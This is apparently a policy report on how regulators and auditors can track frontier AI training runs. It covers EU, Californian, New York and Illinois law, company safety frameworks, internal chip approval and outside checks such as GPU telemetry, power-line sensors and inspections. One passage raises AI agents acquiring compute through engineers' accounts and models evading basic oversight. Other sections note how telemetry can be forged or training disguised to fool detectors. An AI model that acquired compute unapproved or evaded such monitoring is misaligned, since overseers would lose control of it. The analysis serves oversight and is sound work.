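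The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, companies have to set aside computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. This is certainly true of a company that schedules its own chips.

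The provider can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the provider has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, which could help an analyst outside Europe judge whether an in-house run was above or below 10^25.

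These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hyperscaler, the fine could reach billions of euros. Models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

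### California's SB 53

California's law took effect in January 2026. Its text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. The definition does not depend on who owns the machines.

The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material changes the developer makes, but the text doesn't make clear whether harder cases, such as discarded answers, also count.

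Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It does not have to give the compute, chips or site used. Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

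The law requires more of a "large" frontier developer, one that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including those from using a model inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of those internal risks.

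The revenue test counts every company under the same control, so Microsoft could not escape it by training a model through its Irish subsidiary. But the test does not count spending on computing. Reflection AI is due to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power, and a start-up like that could train a frontier model with revenue of less than $500 million a year.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers. That is about 35 minutes of the rent that Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX, so the penalty matters mainly for the publicity. Large developers also write their own frameworks, which weakens enforcement further because a framework that promises very little is hard to breach.

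### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, which brought the act closer to California's law (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). As in California, a frontier developer is anyone who has "trained or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and the threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

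The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Almost any model on public sale would meet this condition. A model trained in Tennessee and used only by the company's staff in California probably would not.

New York requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks, before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, written before Hochul signed the amendments, lists the contents as the company's identity, its contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, information about its owners. New York will therefore collect some of the information that Egan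 and Heim wanted cloud companies to collect through customer screening, whether the developer rents its computers or owns them.

The statement describes the company, not its training runs. A developer renews it every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and helps fund the office that receives it. That office can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it might be able, without a new law, to write a rule asking for the start date and compute of each large run. A developer might challenge such a rule.

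Large developers will also send summaries of risks from internal use to the department every three months, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Sources give conflicting figures for the penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, while the bill summary on BillTrack50 (2026) gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An official should take the figure from the statute.

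### Illinois and its audits

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law generally tracks those of California and New York, so its compute threshold is presumably the same. According to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, as in New York, starting in January 2027. Its summary lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

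Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits. A large frontier developer must undergo one every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference between the three laws. New York's legislators had considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement.

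According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. The ban on financial interests makes the auditor more independent of the developer than an investor like Amazon is of Anthropic.

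The audit may still reveal little about a particular training run. According to Carahsoft, it checks whether the developer complies with its own framework, and the framework concerns risk, not the amount of compute. An auditor might have no reason to look at a model that the company had decided fell below the threshold. The company also decides for itself when it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, and so when the audits begin.

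Federal challenges threaten all three state laws. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's article on New York, the New York and California laws could be prime targets. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If the challenges succeeded, only the voluntary arrangements would still apply to American developers.

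### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Elon Musk represented SpaceX's AI business. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

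The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits": internal controls, a team to make sure the controls worked, an outside auditor and a review by the board. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the controls apply to models during training as well as after release, and cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. Release triggers most of the duties in the three state laws, so on paper the accord applies earlier.

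Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. By mid-October the force was telling developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government could still check their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

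The task force and the signatories agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. The milestones do not include sending an auditor's findings to the government.

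*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published the next day in the newsletter Transformer, described the December date as a deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. The commitment the White House announced is slightly narrower, because it covers only the companies that signed. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the hyperscalers with in-house models, did not sign and so have no auditor deadline, while Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed and has one.

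The companies that did sign may struggle to find good auditors in time. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff the ongoing outside oversight that safety-minded lawmakers want. The audits in Illinois will need people with much the same skills a year later.

### What federal practice requires before a release

No federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The closest measure is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The order's definition does not depend on compute.

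The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model still in development would qualify. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), and the administration shortened the period after industry objected. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of new models.

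*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met the main developers at the White House in early August to settle how this would work. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the administration reportedly finished the framework at about that time but did not publish it. An auditor therefore cannot look up what a developer has agreed to do, and because the test is classified, a developer may not know how close its model is to the threshold.

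In practice the government has more power than the order suggests. In June, after reports that users could get around the safety features of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the government used export controls to direct Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone. Two weeks later, more than 100 approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Four days after that, the government lifted the restrictions, except for Mythos users outside the United States.

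Hashim and colleagues think the administration already runs something like a licensing system, which one of the bills now before Congress would in effect write into law. I would not go quite that far on the evidence of June,

 since the government acted only after Anthropic had released the models. A power to withdraw a model from users is different from a power to approve it beforehand, and neither gives officials a view of the training run.

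Amazon had reportedly raised concerns about Mythos with the Treasury Secretary. Slaughter and May's article does not explain how those concerns arose, so they may be unrelated to the chips Amazon rents to Anthropic. Still, an outside company with close ties to the developer went to the government, and fewer such companies are involved with a model that Google trains and serves entirely on its own machines.

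### Runs under way

Most of these duties begin too late for an official to learn from them that a large run has started. Under SB 53, a newcomer becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a big enough run. Google already has that status, so it files nothing when it starts another run. Its next transparency report is due when it releases the model, which may be months after training ends.

The EU's notification duty is the exception, because it concerns a particular model and can fall due during training. But it applies only to a model the company intends to put on the European market. A developer that had not yet decided where to release a model could argue that it had nothing to notify, since the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

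### Models kept inside the company

A developer can use a model extensively without releasing it, for instance to write code or generate training data for the next model. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only the developer's staff use needs no transparency report.

California and New York partly make up for this with the quarterly summaries. Developers must summarize "any assessment" of internal risk, but their own frameworks largely determine when they make one. The summaries are also confidential, and SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Other states and the federal government would not normally see them, although incident reports can go to the federal government.

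Under the EU AI Act, a company that builds its own model into a product it sells has put that model on the market, so Microsoft could not avoid the Act by using a MAI model only inside Excel. According to the Act's preamble, the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether writing the code for the next Gemini is "essential" to Google's products.

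### Runs below a threshold

MAI-Base-2 shows how much the choice of threshold matters, because its pre-training was probably well above the European threshold but below the American ones.

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. The state laws have no equivalent provision. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings that such models might one day need separate legislation. Narrow models, such as one trained only on biological data, don't meet the definition of a frontier model, however much compute they use, because a frontier model must be general-purpose.

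### Companies that misjudge their own compute

Each law leaves the developer to work out whether its model passes the threshold. A company that wrongly concludes its model is below the threshold, for example by leaving a stage of reinforcement learning out of its calculation, will file nothing. State agencies would have no figure to compare with the company's.

A model's total training compute can also pass a threshold after release. Suppose a company releases a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then improves it each month with more reinforcement learning. Once the total exceeds 10^26, the next substantially modified version needs a transparency report in California. The company decides when the total passed 10^26 and which version counts as substantially modified.

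The EU has better means of catching a mistake. It can ask for the model's documentation, including the training compute, and can designate a model that the provider failed to report. But somebody at the Commission first has to suspect that the compute figure is wrong.

California's legislature seems to have seen the problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for ones that people other than the developer can verify. The law's own whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who allocates chips in a data centre may know the true total but not be one of those employees, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

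### A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP

The table gives the position in early December 2026 for a large company, assuming it releases the model in Europe and the United States.

| Rule | Who has the duty, and the trigger | What the developer files, and when | Enforcement | A model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a model on the EU market; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Notification within two weeks of knowing the model will qualify; documentation on request | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal | Covered, with the extra duties |
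| California SB 53 | Developer of a model above 10^26; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Framework; report at release; summaries of internal risk every three months; incidents in 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California, with a link to New York | As in California, plus a disclosure statement; incidents in 72 hours | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeats, depending on the account | Not covered |
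| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus annual audits from 2028; incidents in 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not covered |
| White House accord | Six signatories; no compute trigger | Auditor by 31 December 2026; board review by 31 January 2027 | None | Covered if the developer signed |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer; cyber ability, as the government tests it | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None in the order | Depends on the test |

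Suppose the company trains the model on a cluster like Microsoft's, with 16,000 GB200 GPUs at 35% utilisation. The run takes about 41 days and passes 10^25 FLOP on the ninth day. Even if the company noticed only then, its notification to the Commission would be due around day 22, with almost three weeks of training left. A company that had planned the run properly would have known much earlier that it would pass 10^25 FLOP, so its notification could be due before the run began.

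In the United States, the same company would not have to file anything with a state for this model, even if a larger model had already required it to publish a framework. If the company were Google, Meta or SpaceX, the accord's internal controls should apply to the training run. Microsoft and Amazon have not promised to apply those controls.

The answer changes if the company continues training. Another 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning on the same cluster, at 20% utilisation, would take about 72 days and bring the total to the state threshold. If the company had intended from the start to go past that total, it would have been a frontier developer under SB 53 from the first day. An outsider could not easily tell which plan the company had, because an estimate of the original run's compute that was too high by a factor of two would already put it at 10^26 FLOP.

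If the company kept the model for its own staff, it would probably not have to notify anyone in Europe or file anything in any of the three states. All these answers would be the same if the machines were rented.

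## Judging a company's internal allocation and approval of large training runs

Most of the state duties begin when a developer releases a model, but the company makes decisions about a training run much earlier. Anthropic negotiates a contract to use Google's TPUs, while Google DeepMind competes for them with Google's other divisions. That internal competition produces budgets, quota changes and job logs that an auditor can ask to see.

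### How a research lab gets its chips

A hyperscaler divides its accelerators between cloud customers, its own products and its research lab. On an earnings call in January 2026, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the company's own products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, come first, then research and development, and Azure, its cloud business, gets the remainder. She added that Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs installed in the previous two quarters. Google's order is a little different. Pichai told investors in July that the company first sets aside what it needs to compete at the frontier. At both companies, model training seems to rank ahead of new cloud customers.

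Meta had no confirmed cloud tenants by early December, so its lab competes for computing power mainly with the systems that choose posts and advertisements. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reports that Amazon is giving up development of Premier, Omni and its image and video generators to concentrate on one frontier model. Amazon had launched Nova 2 Omni only in December 2025. The change presumably frees chips as well as staff, but a product decision like this doesn't reveal how many.

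Now that companies rent out chips on a large scale, it is also possible to estimate the rent a company gives up on an in-house run. SpaceX's original deal with Anthropic works out at about $3,800 per GPU per month, and its deal with Google at about $8,400. At those prices, the 16,000 GPUs that Microsoft used for 38 days to pre-train MAI-Base-2 would have earned between $77 million and $167 million. A cloud manager who loses that much revenue has a reason to count the lab's chips accurately, although the manager and the lab report to the same chief executive.

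Once the lab has its share of the machines, engineers start jobs through a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to free machines. Kubernetes, the open-source system behind the service Amazon used for its first Nova models, can tie each job to a team.

1. An administrator divides the cluster into named areas and gives each team one.
2. The administrator sets a quota for each area, such as 2,000 GPUs at a time.
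3. An engineer submits a job from an account with access to that area and requests a number of GPUs.
4. Kubernetes rejects the job if it would exceed the quota. Otherwise it looks for machines and starts the job when it finds them.

The log can then show which account started the job, in which team's area, and when. Detailed logging is optional in Kubernetes, so an auditor should ask whether the company switched it on and how long it keeps the logs. Even a good log connects a job to a team, not to a model. A long run fails and restarts many times, so it may appear as hundreds of separate jobs, and engineers can name them whatever they like.

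It is harder to establish who may commit thousands of chips for weeks. The safety frameworks of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta don't set a number of chips above which a lab needs permission from outside the lab. Who can approve such a run probably depends on how large a share of the company's computing power the lab already has. MAI-Base-2's 16,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 40,000 H100s, roughly 2.6% of the computing power Epoch AI attributes to Google DeepMind. DeepMind could fit a run of that size within its existing allocation without a new decision by anyone above the lab, while a smaller lab might need approval from the chief executive.

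### Where each company places its safety checks

Deciding that a run is worth the chips is different from deciding that the model is safe to build. Companies address safety in a frontier safety framework, a published document that describes dangerous abilities, the tests for them and the precautions the company will take. California requires large developers to have one that also covers internal governance, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

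The relevant documents for the hyperscalers are Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (revised April 2026), and Amazon's framework (published February 2025). Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year, so an auditor should ask for the record of the 2026 review.

| Company | Before training | During training | Before internal use | Before release | Can the framework stop a run? |
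|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No check specified | Tests on various versions, "as appropriate" | Review of "high-risk" uses once a model reaches certain abilities | Tests before the first external release, then approval by an unnamed "governance function" | Only if security is inadequate |
| Microsoft | No check specified | Benchmarks during and after pre-training, and after post-training | No separate check | Benchmarks again, then approval by executive officers or their delegates | Yes, if Microsoft can't reduce a risk enough |
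| Amazon | No check specified | Tests, with no set schedule | No separate check | Tests, then a decision by senior leadership | No |
| Meta | Plan with expected compute, abilities and uses | Comparison with similar models, with tests usually repeated near the end | Counts as deployment, but not every requirement applies | Approval by the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes, if catastrophic risk is not at an acceptable level |

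Meta comes closest to a check before training. For each frontier model, it sets out in advance how much compute it expects to use and whether it plans to release the model or keep it internal. It then picks comparable models and monitors whether the new one performs better than expected, which can trigger further tests. But Meta doesn't require anyone to approve this forecast before the run starts.

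Microsoft makes the broadest promise to stop, committing to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Before a pause, benchmarks run during pre-training would test general abilities such as mathematics and software engineering, and a strong result would lead to a deeper assessment of dangerous abilities. MAI-Base-2's pre-training took 38 days, so the run could have ended before that assessment did. Microsoft also identifies who approves deployment, but not who would order a pause in training.

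Microsoft's framework would probably have covered that run, because it applies to any model subject to frontier rules under laws such as the EU AI Act. Microsoft also writes in the framework that it operates the infrastructure on which its models "will be trained and deployed". The statement is general, but it strengthens the case that Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 in-house.

In the first version of Meta's framework, the measure for a model at the "critical" level of risk was "Stop". Version 2 changed this to "Develop with Mitigations", so work can continue if safeguards bring the risk down to the moderate level or below. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that has dealt with a danger has less reason to stop. But the change makes the outcome depend more on whether the company thinks its safeguards work.

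Google requires only adequate security to continue developing a model, even after it reaches a dangerous level of ability. This makes some sense for misuse by outsiders, because they cannot use an unreleased model unless they steal it. Google can also accept less security than it recommends if its protection matches or exceeds what other companies give to similar models, so a careless competitor could make Google's check easier to pass.

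The misuse argument doesn't work for a model that speeds up AI research, because the company's own staff are the users. Google therefore extends its review to high-risk internal uses of such models. However, a model reaches the first of Google's two levels for research ability only when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" to a substantial degree. Google can confirm this only after its staff have used the model, so it may apply the strongest controls late.

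Amazon tests models during training but promises only to withhold deployment. By the time its leaders decide whether to deploy a model, the company has paid for the whole run, which may make them reluctant to refuse. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* similarly describes its central oversight process as coming before release.

xAI has a framework too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists xAI among twelve companies whose policies have provisions on accountability. METR published it in December 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI two months later. An auditor should therefore ask which SpaceX or xAI officer now has the authority to refuse a release or interrupt a run at Colossus.

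### What the checks have delayed

The clearest known delay was to a model's release. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Zuckerberg cited Meta's decision to hold back a Muse model over safety and security concerns while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The delay is evidence that concerns inside Meta can affect a launch date, but not that they can interrupt training, because the model already existed.

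In another case, Meta added protections to Muse Spark 1.1 after a check found that the model reached the company's "high risk" level without them. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the protections reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and Meta released the model in July. Three months earlier, it had changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta might have released the model under the old wording too, but an auditor should know which version of the rules applied to each decision.

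Meta adopted version 2 of its framework on 7 April 2026. The next day, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it announced that it had tested the first Muse Spark extensively before deployment. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 28 April, describes that testing as done under the new framework. Meta probably drafted the framework while it was testing the model, which is sensible, but it means that only a dated internal record, not the published documents, could show whether the rules shaped the decision to deploy or the decision shaped the rules.

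### Staff and AI agents who use machines without permission

Cloud providers screen customers because they may not know who is really using their chips. A company that trains in-house has a similar problem if an engineer, an intruder with an engineer's password or an AI agent uses its machines for work that nobody approved.

Hiding a frontier training run from colleagues would be difficult, since it would take chips away from other teams for weeks. A small job is much easier to hide. An engineer could, for example, fine-tune an existing model to remove its safety training, which takes far less compute than training a new one. A job on 1,000 H100s would use less than 0.1% of Google DeepMind's computing power.

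The frameworks mostly treat insiders as people who might steal or tamper with a model. Amazon requires engineers to belong to the right permission group and log in with a hardware token before they can work on a model, and it monitors staff for unusual access. The people who run its data centres cannot access the software running there. Google currently considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff at the levels of model capability it tracks.

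Like customer screening, these controls establish who the user is. An engineer with valid access would pass all of them and could still start a job that no manager had approved. Quotas would catch a job that exceeded the team's allocation, but not an unapproved job that fit within it. To find such jobs, the company has to compare finished jobs with approved projects.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as writing code and launching jobs on their own, make this harder. If an agent works through an engineer's account, the log shows the engineer's name. Meta lists an AI system acquiring computing power for itself as a possible threat, but says this threat needs more research before it can be added to the framework's tests. Google plans regular risk assessments, covering high-risk internal uses, for models that might be able to evade basic oversight. Microsoft tracks the risk of losing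 control of a model but is still working out when that risk would be unacceptable. Amazon's 2025 framework has no category for loss of control.

A company could reduce the problem by giving each agent its own account and a small quota, and requiring a named person to approve any increase. The log would then show which jobs were the engineer's and which were the agent's.

### What an auditor should ask for

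An auditor does better to start with one finished run than with the company's policies. They can choose a large run from the scheduler's logs, so that the company doesn't pick its best-documented one, and then ask for the paperwork. The answers will still come from the company, so the auditor has to check them against outside evidence.

| Question | Document to request | Sign of a formality |
|---|---|---|
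| Who asked for the chips, and why? | Capacity request with the model, number of chips, dates and expected compute | The request is dated after the first job, or has no compute estimate |
| Who agreed, and could they have refused? | Signed approval, and the limits on what each manager can approve | The same person asked and approved |
| Did the run stay within the approval? | Job logs, quota changes and total compute for each stage | The run grew and nobody reviewed it again |
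| Which version of the model did the company test, and when? | Dated test reports that identify the version | Every test took place just before launch |
| Who could have stopped the training? | Written authority, and any past orders to pause | The reviewers could only refuse a release |
| Who used the model before release? | List of internal users and tools, with the risk assessment | Staff used it for months before anyone assessed it |
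| Did any person or agent use chips without approval? | List of cancelled jobs, access reviews and investigations | The company has never looked |

The GPU-hours in the logs should roughly match the GPU-hours approved. For MAI-Base-2, 16,000 GPUs running for 38 days comes to about 14.6 million GPU-hours. If Microsoft's team had requested 15 million, the auditor would have little to question. If the logs showed 25 million, the auditor would want to know whether the extra hours went to experiments, failed attempts or another model.

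An approval is more reliable if the person giving it doesn't benefit from the launch. At Amazon, a report that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold goes to the senior vice president in charge of the team that built it, as well as to the chief security officer and lawyers. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer supervises the testing process and approves deployment. Meta is developing a way for staff to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they choose. It plans to send these reports to the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and an internal governance team, so an employee who thinks either official wrongly approved a model would be reporting the problem partly to that official.

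Meta has one useful protection. It keeps some of its safety tests from the teams that train its models, so that they can't train a model to pass them. At Microsoft, staff who are independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside testers, and the company's framework is subject to internal audit. An auditor should ask for those audit reports, and for the name of the delegate if an executive officer didn't sign an approval personally. At Google, an auditor should first find out who the "governance function" is. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of that document, calls the framework's new governance section thin and notes that it still relies on the company's internal judgement.

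Wording copied from a template can also be a warning sign. METR (2025) published a sample framework with example language and blank sections for companies to complete, and cautioned that it did not consider the sample state of the art. A company that has copied such a template may be following it conscientiously, but an auditor should check that the people named in its framework know their duties.

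The best evidence that reviewers have power is a decision that went against the lab. An auditor should ask for every large run in the past two years that started late, got fewer chips than requested or paused because a reviewer objected. A lab with few large runs may have no such case, but if a lab has approved dozens without changing one, its reviewers may be approving whatever they are sent.

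## Checking a company's account from outside

The logs and approvals that an auditor collects inside a company are only as reliable as the people who keep them. Outside checks can use measurements of the machines, site visits, electricity use and reports from staff. Many of these methods come from research on international agreements, where one government has to check another that may be determined to cheat. A company under domestic law is usually easier to check, because its staff can talk to a regulator and its suppliers keep their own records.

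### Measuring what the chips are doing

Nvidia's GPUs have built-in counters for things like power draw, temperature and memory use, which data centres already read to maintain the machines. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether nine of these counters, read once a second, could show that a chip was training a model. They recorded about 1,400 runs of training, inference and other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, without access to any model, data or code.

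The method works because training on a piece of text takes three times as many operations as running a finished model on it, and so about three times as much energy. When the researchers disguised the training in ways the software had not seen before, accuracy fell to as low as 43%. The software still caught more than 99% of the disguises that used several GPUs at once.

An auditor also needs to know how much computing took place. Chip-hours give only an upper limit, so Heim and colleagues suggest reading counters that record how many operations each chip performed. The total is still an upper limit for any one model, because some of the operations may belong to other work. The company would want to keep these readings from its rivals because they reveal the size and timing of a run, though not a model's contents.

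All of this depends on genuine counter readings. When Anthropic rents from Amazon, Amazon controls the machines underneath Anthropic's software and can read the counters itself. Google controls everything on its own machines, so it could send an auditor fake readings or resend old ones. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold for a hardware owner only if the chips protect the counters from tampering and sign the readings. They tested only Nvidia GPUs, so the method would still need testing on TPUs.

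Detecting training is also less useful for checking a company that openly trains models. If Google says that a cluster is training Gemini, software that detects training there adds nothing. It would help more with a cluster that Google says only serves customers. Even there, the software could misclassify reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage generating answers, which is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart.

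### Sensors the company does not control

An auditor could install separate sensors instead of relying on the company's counters. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to their software. The company can't forge these readings through software, but the auditor needs physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. Covering every chip in a frontier cluster would also require thousands of sensors.

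One meter for the whole building would be much cheaper. The method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) relies on chips in a large training run working in step. They calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, repeating this roughly once a second, so the site's electricity use pulses. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so a billing meter that records only hourly totals would not work.

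In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples and raised false alarms on 1% of samples from a site doing inference. That rate would produce about three false alarms a day, so the method also combines samples into one test over a longer period. Against the best disguise found, the combined test still caught 87% of runs within a day. In a small training experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed.

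These figures come from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of how inference uses power. Their simulated training run used nine-tenths of the power that went to AI work at its site, whereas Google's data centres may mix many jobs. Some legitimate work, such as running a model over a large batch of test questions, could also cause false alarms.

### Inspectors, satellites and electricity bills

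*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* bases its proposed inspections on those of the treaty body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Members declare their facilities, and inspectors visit them and check the declarations against trade and facility records. A member can also request a surprise "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site. Similar checks on data centres would work equally well whether developers rent their computers or own them.

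Human inspectors can follow up an odd answer with a new question, but they may see trade secrets in the process. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing a practice from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors read the logs of monitoring equipment on site while the owner watches. Inspectors can also use common sense, for example by looking further into an AI company's claim that it spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

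The most revealing check is to repeat a small part of the training on computers that both sides trust and see whether the result matches. The comparison would be easier with software like Microsoft's, which produces exactly the same model when a run is repeated. But those computers would need the code, the data and a copy of the partly trained model, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. Regulators currently have much narrower access. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, and the audits in Illinois will cover a company's safety framework.

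Checking satellite images exposes almost none of a company's confidential information, because anybody can buy them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and that its power lines are visible from space. Images can reveal an undeclared site, or show that a building was unfinished when a company claimed to be training there, but they can't show what the chips inside were doing.

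Electricity records are more precise, and the utility keeps its own copy. But power use doesn't rise in proportion to computing, and a meter for the whole site also counts cooling, networking and ordinary servers. Baker and colleagues explain that metering each chip would reduce these errors but require much more equipment. Inspectors would also need to look for backup generators and cables that bypass the meter.

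### What employees might know

A large training run involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 1,254 named contributors to Google's first Gemini models and 529 to Meta's Llama 3. Those lists probably leave out many of the people who run the data centres, buy the chips or pay the bills, and some of them could notice if the company's report was false.

An employee may also have useful information without knowing anything is wrong. A technician might remember that a cluster was busy for two months, but the company reported a 38-day run. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest showing employees the parts of the company's declaration that concern their own work. They also suggest that the company send relevant staff on regular visits to the regulator, so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out.

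A whistleblower program is probably the easiest check to set up, because it needs no new technology and financial regulators already pay for tips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported awarding about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. But a company could limit knowledge of a false report to a few loyal people, and it will need fewer staff as AI takes over more of the work. Some tips will also be mistaken or malicious, and rewards could encourage them. Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that somebody can confirm independently, so investigators would usually have to check even a good tip against the records.

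### Splitting a run into pieces

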